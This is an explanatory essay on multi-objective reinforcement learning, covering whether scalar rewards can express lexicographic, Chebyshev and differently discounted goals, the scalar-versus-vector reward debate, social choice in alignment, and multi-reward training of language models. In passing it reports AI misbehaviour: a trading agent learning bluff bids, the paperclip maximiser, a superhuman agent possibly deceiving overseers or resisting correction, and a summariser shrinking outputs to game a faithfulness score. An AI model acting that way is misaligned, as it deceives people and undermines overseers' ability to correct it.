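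They treat a goal as a ranking of lotteries over *histories*, which are finite sequences of observations and actions. Four of their five conditions are the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, which give every history $h$ a utility $u(h)$. The fifth, *temporal γ-indifference*, concerns what happens when the same step $t$ comes before two different histories $A$ and $B$. In terms of utilities, it requires that

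$$u(t \cdot A) - u(t \cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,\big[u(A) - u(B)\big],$$

where $t \cdot A$ is the history that starts with $t$ and continues with $A$. The factor $\gamma(t)$ lies between 0 and 1 and may depend on the step but not on $A$ or $B$. So an earlier step can shrink the difference between two continuations, but it can't reverse their order.

Bowling and colleagues state the axiom as indifference between two lotteries. When $\gamma(t) = 1$, both are fair coin tosses, the first between $t \cdot A$ and $B$ and the second between $t \cdot B$ and $A$. The agent goes through $t$ with probability 1/2 in both, and the axiom requires it not to care which history $t$ delays.

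They prove, with a computer-checked version of the proof, that a ranking satisfies all five axioms exactly when some Markovian reward $r$ gives

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h).$$

This is the usual discounted total, except that the discount may vary from step to step.

### The axiom that each rule breaks

Bowling and colleagues don't test the Chebyshev rule or the lexicographic order, but both are easy to check. We assume that all the objectives share one discount factor.

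When it averages first, the Chebyshev rule breaks independence, as the coin toss between the power plant's policies A and B showed, but it satisfies the other four axioms. Temporal indifference holds for any rule that averages first, because the two lotteries in the axiom have the same value vector,

$$\frac{\mathbf{r}(t) + \gamma \mathbf{V}_A + \gamma \mathbf{V}_B}{1 + \gamma},$$

so they must tie.

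If the Chebyshev rule scores each episode and then averages the scores, it satisfies the four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms but violates temporal indifference. In Rodriguez-Soto's environment, with ideal point (4, 20) and weights of 1 and 1.1/19, action L's shortfall is 0.9 larger than R's when the actions are considered alone. When the opening reward of (1, 0) precedes both, L's shortfall is 0.1 smaller. $\gamma(t)$ would have to be −1/9 to produce that reversal.

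A lexicographic order of value vectors violates only the continuity axiom. When output is compared first, (4, 4) ranks above (4, 0), but a mixture of (4, 4) with any chance of (0, 10), however small, ranks below (4, 0).

A threshold can violate both independence and continuity. Suppose the operator requires an average water score of at least 4 and then maximises output. C, at (4, 4), meets the requirement and A, at (10, 0), doesn't, so C ranks higher. Now mix each of them half and half with B. C becomes (2, 7) and A becomes (5, 5). Both meet the requirement, but the mixture containing A has more output and now ranks higher, which violates independence. Continuity fails too. (4, 4) ranks above (2, 4), which ranks above A, but mixing (4, 4) with any chance of A lowers the average water score below 4, so the mixture always ranks below (2, 4). Bowling and colleagues give examples of both failures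 for constrained problems.

| Rule | Axiom it breaks |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum | None |
| Chebyshev, averaging first | Independence |
| Chebyshev, scoring each episode first | Temporal indifference |
| Lexicographic | Continuity |
| Minimum on one objective, then maximise another | Independence and continuity |

These axioms cover every conceivable lottery over histories. A designer works with one environment, where many of those lotteries can't occur, so a rule that violates an axiom in general might still agree with some scalar reward there.

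### Why the reward has to be a weighted sum

In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove a result that covers multi-objective rules that average each reward's return before combining the results. They hold the states, transition probabilities, starting distribution and discount factor fixed. If any Markovian reward ranks all policies, including stochastic ones, the same way as the rule, then so does some weighted sum $\sum_i w_i r_i(s,a)$ of the original rewards. The weights may be negative because the theorem doesn't assume any Pareto condition.

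The proof uses the expected discounted visits $x(s,a)$, which also served to show that stationary policies have a convex set of values.

1. A policy's value on each objective is a linear function of its visits. So is its value under the proposed scalar reward.
2. Two policies with the same value vector must tie under the multi-objective rule, so they must also have the same scalar value.
3. Take a policy that gives every action some probability. Its visits can shift a little in any direction that the environment allows. Because the functions are linear, what holds for these small shifts holds for large ones too. So any change in visits that leaves every objective unchanged also leaves the scalar value unchanged.
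4. It is a fact of linear algebra that a linear function with this property is a weighted sum of the others, plus perhaps a constant, which doesn't affect the ranking.

Step 3 needs only one policy of this kind, so the theorem holds without the stronger lemma that Skalse and Abate cite. According to that lemma, the set of possible visits has no boundary points, which can't be right as stated because deterministic policies lie on its boundary.

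The result closely resembles Harsanyi's theorem, but Harsanyi allowed any lottery over outcomes, and here the only lotteries are those that some policy produces.

### The exceptions

Skalse and Abate conclude that no Markovian reward reproduces a lexicographic ranking if at least two objectives really differ. A scalar reward that did so could never reverse a strict preference under the first objective. An earlier theorem about pairs of rewards then implies that it would rank all policies exactly as the first objective does. It would therefore tie policies that have equal output but different water scores, which the lexicographic order separates.

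The exceptions are objectives that never break a tie on the first. Such an objective can score every policy the same, rank all policies as the first one does, or rank them in exactly the opposite order. For example, if the first objective is output and revenue always rises with output, two policies that tie on output also tie on revenue.

A Markovian reward can express maximin, which ranks policies by their lowest score, only if the same objective is lowest under every policy. In that case, the reward for that objective is enough. The same is true of the Chebyshev rule with a fixed ideal point, which is maximin after each objective is shifted and rescaled. In the motorway example, quietness had the largest shortfall under every policy we considered, so a reward for quietness alone would rank those policies as tied, as the Chebyshev rule did.

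The maximin result needs one more exception. Suppose the second objective is always twice the first, and scores can be positive or negative. Neither objective is always lowest, because the first is lower when scores are positive and the second is lower when they are negative. But both objectives and their minimum rank policies the same way, so either objective's reward reproduces the maximin ranking.

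Skalse and Abate prove similar results for a rule that counts how many thresholds a policy meets and for a rule that maximises one objective subject to a minimum on another.

### The whole ranking or only the best policy

The discussion so far assumes that the reward must reproduce the whole ranking of policies. If it only has to put the right policy first, a suitable Markovian reward exists for any deterministic, stationary policy, as Skalse and Abate acknowledge. The designer can make that policy the unique best one by assigning a reward of 0 to the action it takes in each state and −1 to every other action.

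The power plant shows what this involves. Suppose the controller makes a single choice among A, B and C, and the designer pays 1 for C and 0 for the others. C is now the unique best policy, although no weighted sum with positive weights ever put it first. The theorem still applies, because this reward gives every policy a value of

$$5 - \tfrac12 V_1 - \tfrac12 V_2.$$

It is a weighted sum with negative weights. It puts C first because C has the lowest total of output and clean water, and it ranks C above a fair coin toss between A and B, even though the coin toss is better on both objectives.

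Even on this weaker standard, some sets of policies can't be the set of best policies for any reward. Skalse and Abate show that a set of stationary policies can be the full set of best policies for some reward only if it contains exactly the policies that choose from a fixed list of permitted actions in each state. So no Markovian reward makes "play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability" the only best policy. No Markovian reward makes the coin toss between A and B uniquely best either, although the Chebyshev rule does when it averages first.

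A scalar reward can also fail to express a preference over combinations of actions. Suppose the plant has a morning and an evening shift, and in each shift running hard adds (5, 0) and treating waste adds (0, 5). If the operator scores each day by the Chebyshev rule, the best plans are to do one of each, in either order. If the evening state doesn't record what happened in the morning, a scalar reward that makes both plans best must value the two actions equally in each shift, so running hard twice is also best. The designer can still choose a reward that makes only one of the two plans best.

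Skalse and Abate demand the whole ranking because training almost never finds the best policy in a complex environment, such as a robotics task. The reward therefore has to rank the imperfect policies correctly, since the agent will end up with one of them. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, adopt the same standard because a correct ranking is more likely to give the agent a useful training signal. Bowling and colleagues add that if a goal is just a policy, an intelligent agent only has to work out how to carry it out.

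This reason is convincing against the reward that assigns 1 to C. The designer had to know the answer was C before writing that reward, and an agent that hasn't found C learns nothing from it about whether A is better than B. But the reason only justifies requiring a reward that ranks policies *approximately* correctly, since that is what the agent needs. The theorem's requirement is stricter, because a single misranked pair disqualifies a reward even if the two policies are almost identical.

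The size of the mistakes depends on the rule. For a lexicographic order of two objectives, the designer can use the sum $W V_1 + V_2$ with a large $W$. If the scores on the second objective span a range of $D$, and training stops within $\varepsilon$ of the best sum, the agent loses at most

$$\frac{D + \varepsilon}{W}$$

on the first objective and at most $\varepsilon$ on the second, compared with the lexicographically best policy. With $D = 10$, $W = 1{,}000$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, the loss on the first objective is at most 0.011. So here the impossibility matters little, apart from the trouble that very large weights cause in training.

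The Chebyshev rule has no such guarantee. When the rule averages first, its best policy is the coin toss, which a weighted sum can rank first only in a tie with A and B. An agent could therefore maximise the sum and still return A, which has a shortfall of 10 instead of the coin toss's 5. This makes Skalse and Abate's demand much more compelling for the Chebyshev rule than for strict priorities. They leave open how much a designer could lose in general by approximating a multi-objective rule with a scalar reward.

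### Rules that have no best policy

Asking for only the best policy assumes that there is one. Rodriguez-Soto shows that a rule can rank every policy sensibly and still have no best one, even in a tiny environment. An agent chooses once between rewards of (1, 0) and (0, 1). Suppose the operator cares most about the second objective but insists on some of the first, and uses the utility function

$$f(V_1, V_2) = \tfrac12 V_1 + V_2 + \mathbf{1}[V_1 > 0],$$

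where the last term is 1 if $V_1$ is positive and 0 otherwise. This function increases with both scores. If the agent takes the first action with probability $p$, its utility is $2 - p/2$ for any positive $p$, so a smaller $p$ is always better. But at $p = 0$ the bonus disappears and the utility falls to 1. The agent can get as close to 2 as it likes without reaching it.

The jump in the function causes this. For rules that average first, Rodriguez-Soto proves that any *continuous* utility function has a best policy from any given starting state, and that one such policy is stationary, though it may have to randomise. This is because the attainable value vectors form a closed and bounded set, and a continuous function on such a set reaches its maximum. The Chebyshev rule is continuous, so it has a best policy from each state, though that policy may differ between states. For rules that score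 each episode before averaging, the paper's extension of the result relies on an unproved assumption about which returns stationary policies can produce.

Scoring each episode first also makes it harder to find one policy that is best from every state. Another of Rodriguez-Soto's examples shows that an increasing function of a weighted sum no longer guarantees such a policy, even with a single objective. The agent first earns 10, then chooses between a certain 19 and a gamble that gives 30 or 10 with equal chance. The utility of a total $x$ is $x$ up to 10, $200 + 19(x - 20)$ from 10 to 20, and $10x$ above 20.

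| Choice | Expected utility from the start | Expected utility one step later |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble | 300 | 155 |
| Certain 19 | 290 | 181 |

Judged from the start, the gamble is better because the 10 earned before it brings the total to at least 20. One step later, an agent that forgets this 10 sees a real risk of getting only 10, so it takes the certain amount.

When a ranking has a best policy in each state, Rodriguez-Soto's utility function has the same best policies as the ranking. But the function takes the whole value vector as its input, so it can't generally be expressed as a Markovian reward that an agent collects one step at a time.

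A more practical target is a function whose best policies come within a small distance of the right values. Rodriguez-Soto cites 2025 work by Macau and colleagues that uses deep reinforcement learning to find weights that do this for lexicographic orders in large environments. This is consistent with the bound for large weights, which allows a small loss on the first objective.

### Objectives with different discount rates

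Weighted sums have passed every test so far only because all the objectives had the same discount factor. Pitis gives an example where the discount factors differ, in which an agent chooses each day between work and play. A day of play is worth 0.5 on the play objective, which has a discount factor of 0.5. A day of work is worth 0.3 on the work objective, which has a discount factor of 0.9. The agent adds the two values with equal weights.

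| Plan | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Always play | 0.5 / (1 − 0.5) | 1.00 |
| Always work | 0.3 / (1 − 0.9) | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 0.5 + 0.9 × 3 | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.81 × 3 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow on. But tomorrow the agent faces the same choice with the same numbers, so it plays again and postpones work by another day. It ends up playing forever, which is the worst of the four plans.

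Pitis proves that this problem is general. Suppose the agent has three policies, none of which is a mixture of the other two, and the separate rankings all satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms and dynamic consistency, which rules out changes of mind like this one. Then no overall ranking can satisfy those axioms, dynamic consistency and Pareto indifference, give every objective some influence, and work for all discount factors.

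1. By Harsanyi's theorem, overall value is a weighted sum of the values on the objectives, with the same weights in every state.
2. By dynamic consistency, overall value has the Bellman form, with a discount factor $\gamma$ of its own.
3. Find two options that tie on play but differ on work. The overall difference between them comes entirely from work.
4. Delay both options by one step. The difference on work shrinks by a factor of 0.9, so the overall difference does too, and $\gamma$ must be 0.9.
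5. The same argument with two options that tie on work shows that $\gamma$ must be 0.5, which is a contradiction.

This result is harder to dismiss than the one about whole rankings, because in the example a Markovian reward can't even make the best plan, "play once, then work", the unique optimum. The environment has only one state, so such a reward makes either work or play the better choice every day, or makes them tie.

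A designer can avoid the contradiction by giving all the objectives the same discount factor. This is easy to justify if discounting serves only to keep totals finite, but harder if the objectives represent people who differ in patience, such as a couple who share a household robot.

### Letting the reward depend on the past

Pitis's own solution keeps the different discount factors and has the agent multiply each objective's weight by that objective's discount factor after each step. Play and work both start with a weight of 1. On the second day, the weight of play is 0.5 and the weight of work is 0.9, so playing is worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and working is worth 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. The agent therefore works as planned.

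The reward is now non-Markovian in the original states, but it becomes Markovian again if the state includes one extra number per objective. This is far more tractable than including the whole history, since the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length. When the discount factors are constant, as here, adding the current day to the state is enough.

A drawback is that the first day's preferences determine what the agent does on every later day. The weight on play keeps shrinking relative to the weight on work, so the agent never plays again, even if it later wants to. Pitis considers this unacceptable over long periods, because people shouldn't be stuck with the preferences of their ancestors. One compromise is to reset the weights every $N$ steps. Another is to move them part of the way back towards current preferences at each step. In a version where the agent gradually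 comes to value a day of play every ten days, moving the weights back slowly leads it to play once, work for 23 days and then play every tenth day. Judged by the first day's preferences, this schedule is worth 3.163 out of a possible 3.2.

Memory can also rescue the Chebyshev rule when it scores each episode first. Bowling and colleagues point out that the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms alone are enough for a scalar reward that depends on the whole history. The reward for a step is simply the change in utility that it causes,

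$$r(t \mid h) = u(h \cdot t) - u(h),$$

where $h \cdot t$ is the history so far followed by the step. In the two-shift plant, let the utility be minus the largest shortfall from (10, 10). It starts at −10. Running hard in the morning brings the total to (5, 0) and leaves the utility at −10, so the reward is 0. Treating waste in the evening then brings the total to (5, 5), for a reward of 5, whereas running hard again earns nothing. An agent that maximises the sum of these rewards alternates between the two, as the operator wanted.

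To predict these rewards, the agent has to keep a running total for each objective, which multiplies the number of states. If a plant has 100 states and each of two totals can be any whole number from 0 to 100, the agent needs about a million states. A third objective would raise that to about 100 million. The rewards can also arrive late. In the example, neither morning choice earns anything immediately, so the agent has to learn the value of each from the evening's reward.

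Skalse and Abate show that changing the reward itself generally can't replace the extra states. If the discount factor is at least 0.5 and two Markovian rewards rank every sequence of states and actions the same way, then one return is a positive multiple of the other, plus a constant. So no Markovian reward has a return equal to, for example, the logarithm of another reward's return, which a designer might want to use to discourage risk. The theorem covers all sequences, including those that can't occur in a given environment. In an environment where states never repeat, so that each final state identifies the whole path, the designer can assign any utility at the last step. Skalse and Abate object that this requires detailed knowledge of the environment and that the reward would no longer work in a different one.

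Letting the reward depend on the past doesn't help with the other two cases. Any scalar reward still gives a coin toss between two policies the average of their values. It therefore can't rank the toss between A and B above both of them, as the Chebyshev rule does when it averages the value vectors before scalarising. A scalar reward also can't reproduce a full lexicographic order once the agent may randomise, because by Debreu's result no real-valued function can represent that order.

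Subramani and colleagues find the same pattern in a comparison of 17 ways to specify an agent's objective. *Reward machines*, which attach a finite memory to the reward, can express some rankings that a non-linear function of an average return can't, and vice versa. Subramani and colleagues suspect that none of the most expressive methods, which can represent everything that the methods below them can, is practical to optimise in general.

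## Whether aligned agents need vector rewards

In 2021 one group of researchers proposed that maximising a scalar reward, which is a single number, could produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Another group replied that a scalar reward was not enough for general intelligence and was too dangerous for an agent that should serve human interests.

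### The case for a single reward

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) proposes that an agent that maximises one reward in a rich environment would develop most or all of the abilities that make up intelligence. A squirrel that only minimises hunger needs perception to find good nuts, memory to recall where it hid them, and social skill to mislead thieves. The program AlphaZero learned Go from a reward of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 until the end, and discovered new openings. The choice of reward may hardly matter. An agent that earned a point for each round pebble, for example, might learn about tides, invent machinery and found a company to collect more.

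The reward-is-enough hypothesis is about abilities. Silver and colleagues distinguish it in a footnote from Sutton's reward hypothesis, which holds that rewards can represent all goals. The proof that no scalar reward reproduces a strict order of priority counts only against Sutton's hypothesis. A squirrel could still become clever by minimising hunger, even if hunger is a poor summary of what is good for it.

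Silver and colleagues claim in passing that a scalar reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives, different trade-offs over time, and attitudes to risk. A Markovian reward can't represent some of these trade-offs and attitudes to risk, as the examples of work and play and of the logarithm of a return showed. But Silver and colleagues let each observation, including the reward, depend on the whole history, and a reward of that kind can express both examples. It still can't express an exact lexicographic order, or a rule like Chebyshev's applied after averaging.

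Some critics rejected the hypothesis on broader grounds that would apply equally to vector rewards. TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) called it so vague that it was almost meaningless, and Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, traced it to behaviourism and to the self-interested "economic man" of political economy.

Silver and Sutton (2025) returned to the subject in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, conceding that pursuing a single reward signal seems, at first sight, unsuited to an AI that users can steer. They want agents to learn from measurements such as heart rates, exam results and carbon dioxide levels. A neural network would combine these signals to fit each user's goal, so a request to get fitter might produce a reward based on heart rate, sleep and steps. Feedback on the user's satisfaction would then correct the network over time.

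The network still "outputs a scalar reward", so their position on that point hasn't changed. But the essay puts much more emphasis on combining many signals, tailoring the combination to the user and revising it when it goes wrong, all of which supporters of vector rewards had asked for.

### Five arguments for vectors

*Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) replies to the original hypothesis. Its arguments about aligned agents need different kinds of support.

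| Argument | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| A scalar reward can't express some trade-offs | Theorems, with exceptions |
| An agent that has learned each objective can adapt when priorities change | Engineering convenience |
| Unbounded pursuit of one number is dangerous | An empirical bet that separate objectives reduce the danger |
| People disagree and revise their values | A fact about people, plus engineering convenience |
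| Separate objectives make decisions easier to explain and review | Engineering convenience, plus a bet that reviewers will catch mistakes |

Vamplew and colleagues point out that weighted sums miss policies on concave parts of the Pareto front and that no scalar can represent a lexicographic order. Both points are true, but how much they matter in practice varies. An agent that may randomise loses nothing on average when a weighted sum misses policy C, and a large weight on one objective comes close to giving it strict priority.

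Their further claim that an agent with vector rewards can directly optimise any measure of utility is too optimistic. Standard Q-learning with vector rewards usually failed on the spaceship problem, and some utility functions have no best policy.

They also appeal to biology. Animals have separate drives for food, water and company, and the brain trades these off differently as circumstances change, so food is worth more to a hungry animal. This is good evidence against fixed weights but weaker evidence against scalar rewards, because a scalar reward can depend on how hungry the animal is.

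**Adaptability.** Suppose the operator of the power plant trains a controller with weights of 0.6 on output and 0.4 on clean water. Policy A scores 6, and B and C both score 4. After a drought, she swaps the weights, so B now scores 6 while C still scores 4. A controller that learned the value vectors can compute the new scores and switch to B without further training, but one that learned only the weighted sums can't.

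*Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning: A Tool for Pluralistic Alignment* (Vamplew, Foale and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that learns a set of policies on the Pareto front and watches how a person reacts to each action. If the person seems displeased, the agent apologises, updates its model of what that person wants, and selects another policy.

This convenience requires the agent to learn about policies it may never use. Deschamps, Chaput and Matignon (2024), in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning: an ethical perspective*, warn that the full front can be too large to compute in practice. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues add that most algorithms are efficient only for a few objectives, usually two to four, whereas one well-known theory of human values lists ten. For large models, they describe a method that needs less computation: train one copy of the model per objective, then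 average the copies' parameters in proportions the user chooses.

Stored value vectors also don't help with an objective that nobody measured. If the neighbours start to complain about noise, the controller has to learn how loud each policy is.

Vector and scalar rewards differ less for an agent that can predict the consequences of its actions. Silver and Sutton describe a health assistant that predicts how its advice will affect a user's heart rate and sleep. Its reward is a scalar, but it has learned to predict each quantity separately. If the user's priorities change, it could apply the new reward to those predictions and plan again.

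Vamplew and colleagues illustrate the danger by comparing the pebble collector to the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine enslaves humanity and uses up all available resources to make paperclips. Their more ordinary example is software that trades a household's solar power and learns to submit bluff bids because bluffing is profitable.

Adding objectives doesn't remove the danger by itself. Suppose the designer of the pebble collector adds a score from 0 to 10 for the health of the river, with a weight of 1, and gives each pebble a weight of 0.001. Any haul of more than 10,000 pebbles then outweighs even the highest river score. A scalar reward can prevent this by counting only the first thousand pebbles. The river's safety depends on the formula and on whether the designer thought of the river at all. Designers who list their objectives separately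 may forget fewer of them, but that needs evidence.

Silver and Sutton propose to address the paperclip problem by changing the reward at the first signs of human concern, though they say there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment". Changing the reward works only if people notice the problem in time and the agent lets them correct it.

Philosophers disagree about ethics, moral intuitions differ between cultures and political parties, and priorities change. Vamplew and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect to specify an agent's rewards correctly the first time. They add that the engineers of a self-driving car are rarely ethicists or lawyers, so other people have to decide how to trade off travel time, energy use and the risk of harm, and they need to see the options. This is a strong argument against fixing the weights permanently. A designer can also revise a scalar reward, as Silver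 and Sutton intend, so the advantage of a vector here is that it is easier to revise.

Keeping the reward values separate makes a controller's choices easier to explain and review. If the operator asks why the river is dirty, a controller trained on the weighted sum can only report that A scored 6 and C scored 4. One that keeps the values separate can report that A gives full output and no clean water, that C would give 4 of each, and that the Chebyshev rule would have ranked C first.

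Vamplew and colleagues build this into a *review-and-adjust cycle*:

1. The agent learns a set of policies that covers every utility function its users might have.
2. It selects the policy that best fits the current utility function.
3. It carries out that policy, and an overseer reviews the result, either after an incident or at a regular inspection. The overseer can be a person, the agent itself or another AI.

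How to correct the agent depends on what went wrong. If the agent made the wrong trade-off, it selects a different policy without retraining. If its estimates were wrong or very uncertain, it trains further on the same objectives. If an objective was missing, the designer has to change the model.

In one of their examples, a parrot gets loose in an automated factory. The agent recognises that it is an animal but has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production. It should ask a person, or shut down safely if it can't reach one. If the parrot flies into the production line, the agent has to act at once and report the decision for review.

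A designer can get some of these benefits while still training on a scalar, by recording each part of the reward and training a separate predictor for it. Reviewers can then use the predictions to explain the agent's decisions, though the agent doesn't use them to make those decisions. Either way, the quality of the review depends on the reviewer's ability. Vamplew and colleagues acknowledge that a superhuman agent might deceive its overseers, or reason in ways too complex for them to follow, but they think it is still better to attempt oversight than not to.

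### Combining the objectives later

Some supporters of vector rewards accept that the objectives must eventually be combined into one number, the utility a user gets from a policy. *Why Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning?* (Roijers, Whiteson and colleagues, 2015) grants this but argues that writing down that utility is sometimes impossible, undesirable or infeasible when the agent has to learn. On this view, the disagreement is mostly about when to combine the objectives. An operator who already knows her utility function and wants to apply it to each episode gains only convenience from a vector.

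Any agent that acts has in effect ranked its options. A controller that runs policy A has put A above B and C, whatever its reward looked like. This is a more sweeping objection, but it proves little, because a reward that merely reproduces a choice, like the one that assigned 1 to C, can't help anyone make that choice. Silver and colleagues also note that a suitably chosen reward can encode any behaviour, and say they intend a much stronger claim.

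Bad measurement is a more serious problem. Suppose someone installs the plant's water sensor upstream of the discharge pipe, so that policy A appears to score (10, 10). A seems to dominate B and C, so any rule that satisfies the strong Pareto condition must rank it first. The Chebyshev rule also ranks it first, because A's shortfall appears to be zero. Keeping the objectives separate does not protect against this error. A count of fish downstream would expose it, but someone has to think of adding that count. Vamplew and colleagues contend that several rewards are usually easier to specify than one that captures everything. That is plausible, because a designer can check each reward separately. However, easy mistakes in several rewards can still add up to a bad specification.

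Computing the Pareto front and leaving the choice to people avoids picking a rule in advance. It works well if one person makes the choice and knows what she wants. But suppose a committee of three has to choose a policy for the plant by majority vote:

- The manager ranks the policies A, C, B.
- A neighbour, who wants a cleaner river but also some electricity, ranks them C, B, A.
- A conservation officer ranks them B, A, C, because if the river can't be clean, the plant should at least earn enough to restore another one.

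A beats C, C beats B and B beats A, each by two votes to one, so the committee still faces Arrow's problem when it chooses from the agent's front. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues accept that choosing by consultation or voting takes time and has the known limitations of voting systems. The front still improves the discussion, because the committee can see what each policy would achieve before it votes.

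### When the objectives are people

Anonymity and non-dictatorship have little appeal for objectives such as output and clean water, but they become compelling when each objective represents a person.

*AI Alignment and Social Choice* (Mishra, 2023) applies Arrow's theorem to learning from human feedback, in which people compare a language model's responses and training favours the kind they prefer. If the rule for combining the raters' rankings meets Arrow's other conditions, one rater decides everything. Mishra concludes that no voting rule can align a model while respecting democratic norms.

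That conclusion holds only if the rule uses rankings alone. Developers typically train a *reward model*, a network that learns to give preferred responses higher numerical scores. If a developer treats one rater's scores as comparable with another's, the theorem no longer applies, but the developer has to justify the comparison.

Mishra also uses Amartya Sen's theorem that no rule can always respect both unanimous preferences and the private choices of at least two people. Sen's example involves two men, one of them a prude, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. The prude wants nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let the other man enjoy it. The other man most wants the prude to read it. His second choice is to read it himself, and his last is for nobody to read it.

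1. Whether the prude reads the book is his own business, so "nobody" ranks above "the prude".
2. Whether the other man reads it is his business, so "the other man" ranks above "nobody".
3. Both men rank "the prude" above "the other man", which completes a cycle.

Mishra's example, in which two raters judge statements on whether a political party is fascist, doesn't produce this conflict, because under the rankings he gives, the statement that the party is not fascist satisfies every condition. The theorem is still correct. Based on his results, Mishra recommends that developers publish their voting rules and build models for narrower groups of users. Separate models would protect many private choices but wouldn't settle Sen's case, because the prude also cares about what the other man reads.

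Adding up people's rewards raises the problem of scale again. Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) note in *Policy Aggregation* that an agent that infers people's rewards from their behaviour can't distinguish a reward from the same reward doubled, although doubling one person's reward can change which policy has the highest sum. They therefore adapt voting rules to policies. In their version of Borda counting, a policy's score from each person is the share of all possible policies that the person ranks below it, measured by volume in the space of expected visits to state-action pairs.

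Suppose one person cares only about output, another cares only about clean water, and the controller may mix A, B and C in any proportions. A fair coin toss between A and B beats 58% of the mixtures on output and 58% on water, for a total of 1.17. This is the highest possible total, compared with 1 for A and 0.8 for C. Doubling anyone's scores doesn't change the result. But if an engineer adds a second button that does exactly what A does, more of the possible mixtures favour output, and the winner moves from (5, 5) to about (6.1, 3.9). The method avoids comparing people's scales by making the result depend on the list of available actions, much as rescaling by range does.

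Vamplew, Foale and colleagues suggest giving each person an objective and then applying a fair utility function. One such function gives the largest weights to the lowest scores, like the rule with weights of two thirds and one third, so it needs scores that are comparable between people. Another is Nash's product, which needs only a meaningful zero for each person. They warn that a single utility function fixed in advance might represent average preferences and neglect minorities.

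They also describe a two-level version in which the objectives are values such as safety and honesty, each person has a utility function over them, and a fair rule combines these utilities across people. Two people can then agree on the facts about a policy but weigh them differently. This version needs data on what many different people want, but the best dataset they cite is entirely in English and comes from online workers.

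### Training language models on several rewards

Most of this work treats training a language model as a one-step problem, in which the prompt is the state and the whole response is the action. This removes much of the expressiveness argument for vector rewards, because any function of one response's scores, including the Chebyshev rule, is an ordinary scalar reward, and there are no running totals to track. Vectors are strictly necessary only for rules that combine averages over many responses.

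Most developers add the rewards together. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) gives the example of Kimi k1.5, a 2025 model whose training added an explicitly weighted length reward to the original reward. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) calls the weighted sum the dominant practical workaround, but says that it is sensitive to the scale of each reward, that the rewards may not be calibrated to one another, and that their updates can pull the model in opposite directions.

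Developers often also penalise a model for moving away from a reference model. *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (2026), which looks for a small set of models to serve users who weight the rewards differently, includes such a penalty. If the reference model chooses A and B equally often, the usual penalty has the same effect as the bonus for randomising, so it lets a weighted sum select a particular mixture of the two.

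Some recent methods keep the scores separate for longer. In GRPO, a common training method, the model writes several responses to each prompt. GRPO adds up each response's rewards, subtracts the group's average total, and divides by the group's standard deviation. *GDPO* (2026) normalises each reward separately in this way, then adds the results. The table compares the two methods on four invented responses, leaving out a final rescaling that doesn't affect their order.

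| Response | Correct | Right format | Add, then normalise | Normalise, then add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | −1.73 | −1.58 |

Correct answers are rarer than well-formatted ones in this group, so separate normalisation favours the first response. If the third response had been correct but badly formatted, the second would have ranked above the first. The order of two responses therefore depends on the other responses in the group, which violates independence.

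*BalCapRL* (2026), on image captioning, proves that adding rewards before normalising them discards information about how responses trade one reward against another. A designer who chose the weights carefully would want this, since responses with equal totals are meant to tie. But weights for language models are often guesses, and normalising each reward separately may then help. *GDPO* reports better learning of both correctness and format on a tool-calling task. *SAW* (2026) instead changes the weights during training, to reduce noise from objectives the model has nearly mastered, and reports consistent gains on two families of tasks.

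In *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025), Lu, Wang and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters to solve mathematics problems correctly, briefly and clearly. One of their methods multiplies the weighted sum of rewards by a factor between 0.5 and 2, which is larger when the model has just extended its Pareto front. Across three training algorithms and three sets of weights, this method beat fixed weights on all three objectives in four of nine comparisons and had mixed results in the other five. In the best case for GRPO, accuracy rose from 0.832 to 0.850 and the average response shortened from 701 to 619 tokens (pieces of words).

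These gains are little evidence of how best to combine objectives, because multiplying the whole sum by one factor leaves the objectives' relative weights unchanged. Standard GRPO would cancel the factor when it divides by the standard deviation, so the gains with GRPO may be due to chance unless the paper's version omits that step. The second method changes the weights based on how much learning each objective improves the model overall, and it reportedly beat all three sets of fixed weights.

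They also tested the method from *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (2025), which guarantees convergence to a point where no small change improves every objective, though such a point can still be poor on all of them. In their own reimplementation, the method's accuracy was between 0.34 and 0.38, compared with 0.78 to 0.84 for fixed weights.

*Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (Lu and Jiang, 2026) makes the broadest comparison. It tests nine established ways of combining objectives, including the weighted sum and the smooth Chebyshev rule, and a new one, COVER. It checks for *interference*, in which one objective falls well below its peak during training while another improves. On mathematics problems, interference occurred in 19 of 30 runs, and accuracy was always the objective that fell.

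In one severe failure, a model trained with a weighted sum to summarise news articles shortened its summaries from 44 tokens to about 4. Its faithfulness score rose because a four-token summary can't contain many errors, but its score for covering the article fell from 0.24 to 0.05.

Lu and Jiang prove that a small training step raises the average on an objective if responses that do well on that objective also tend to have high combined scores, and lowers it if they tend to have low combined scores. The power plant example shows that a falling average isn't always a fault. A controller that starts by choosing A, B and C equally often averages about 4.7 on each objective. If the designer scores each choice by the Chebyshev rule with equal weights, training moves the controller towards C, and both averages fall to 4. This is the intended result, because the rule favors balance in each episode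 over a good average.

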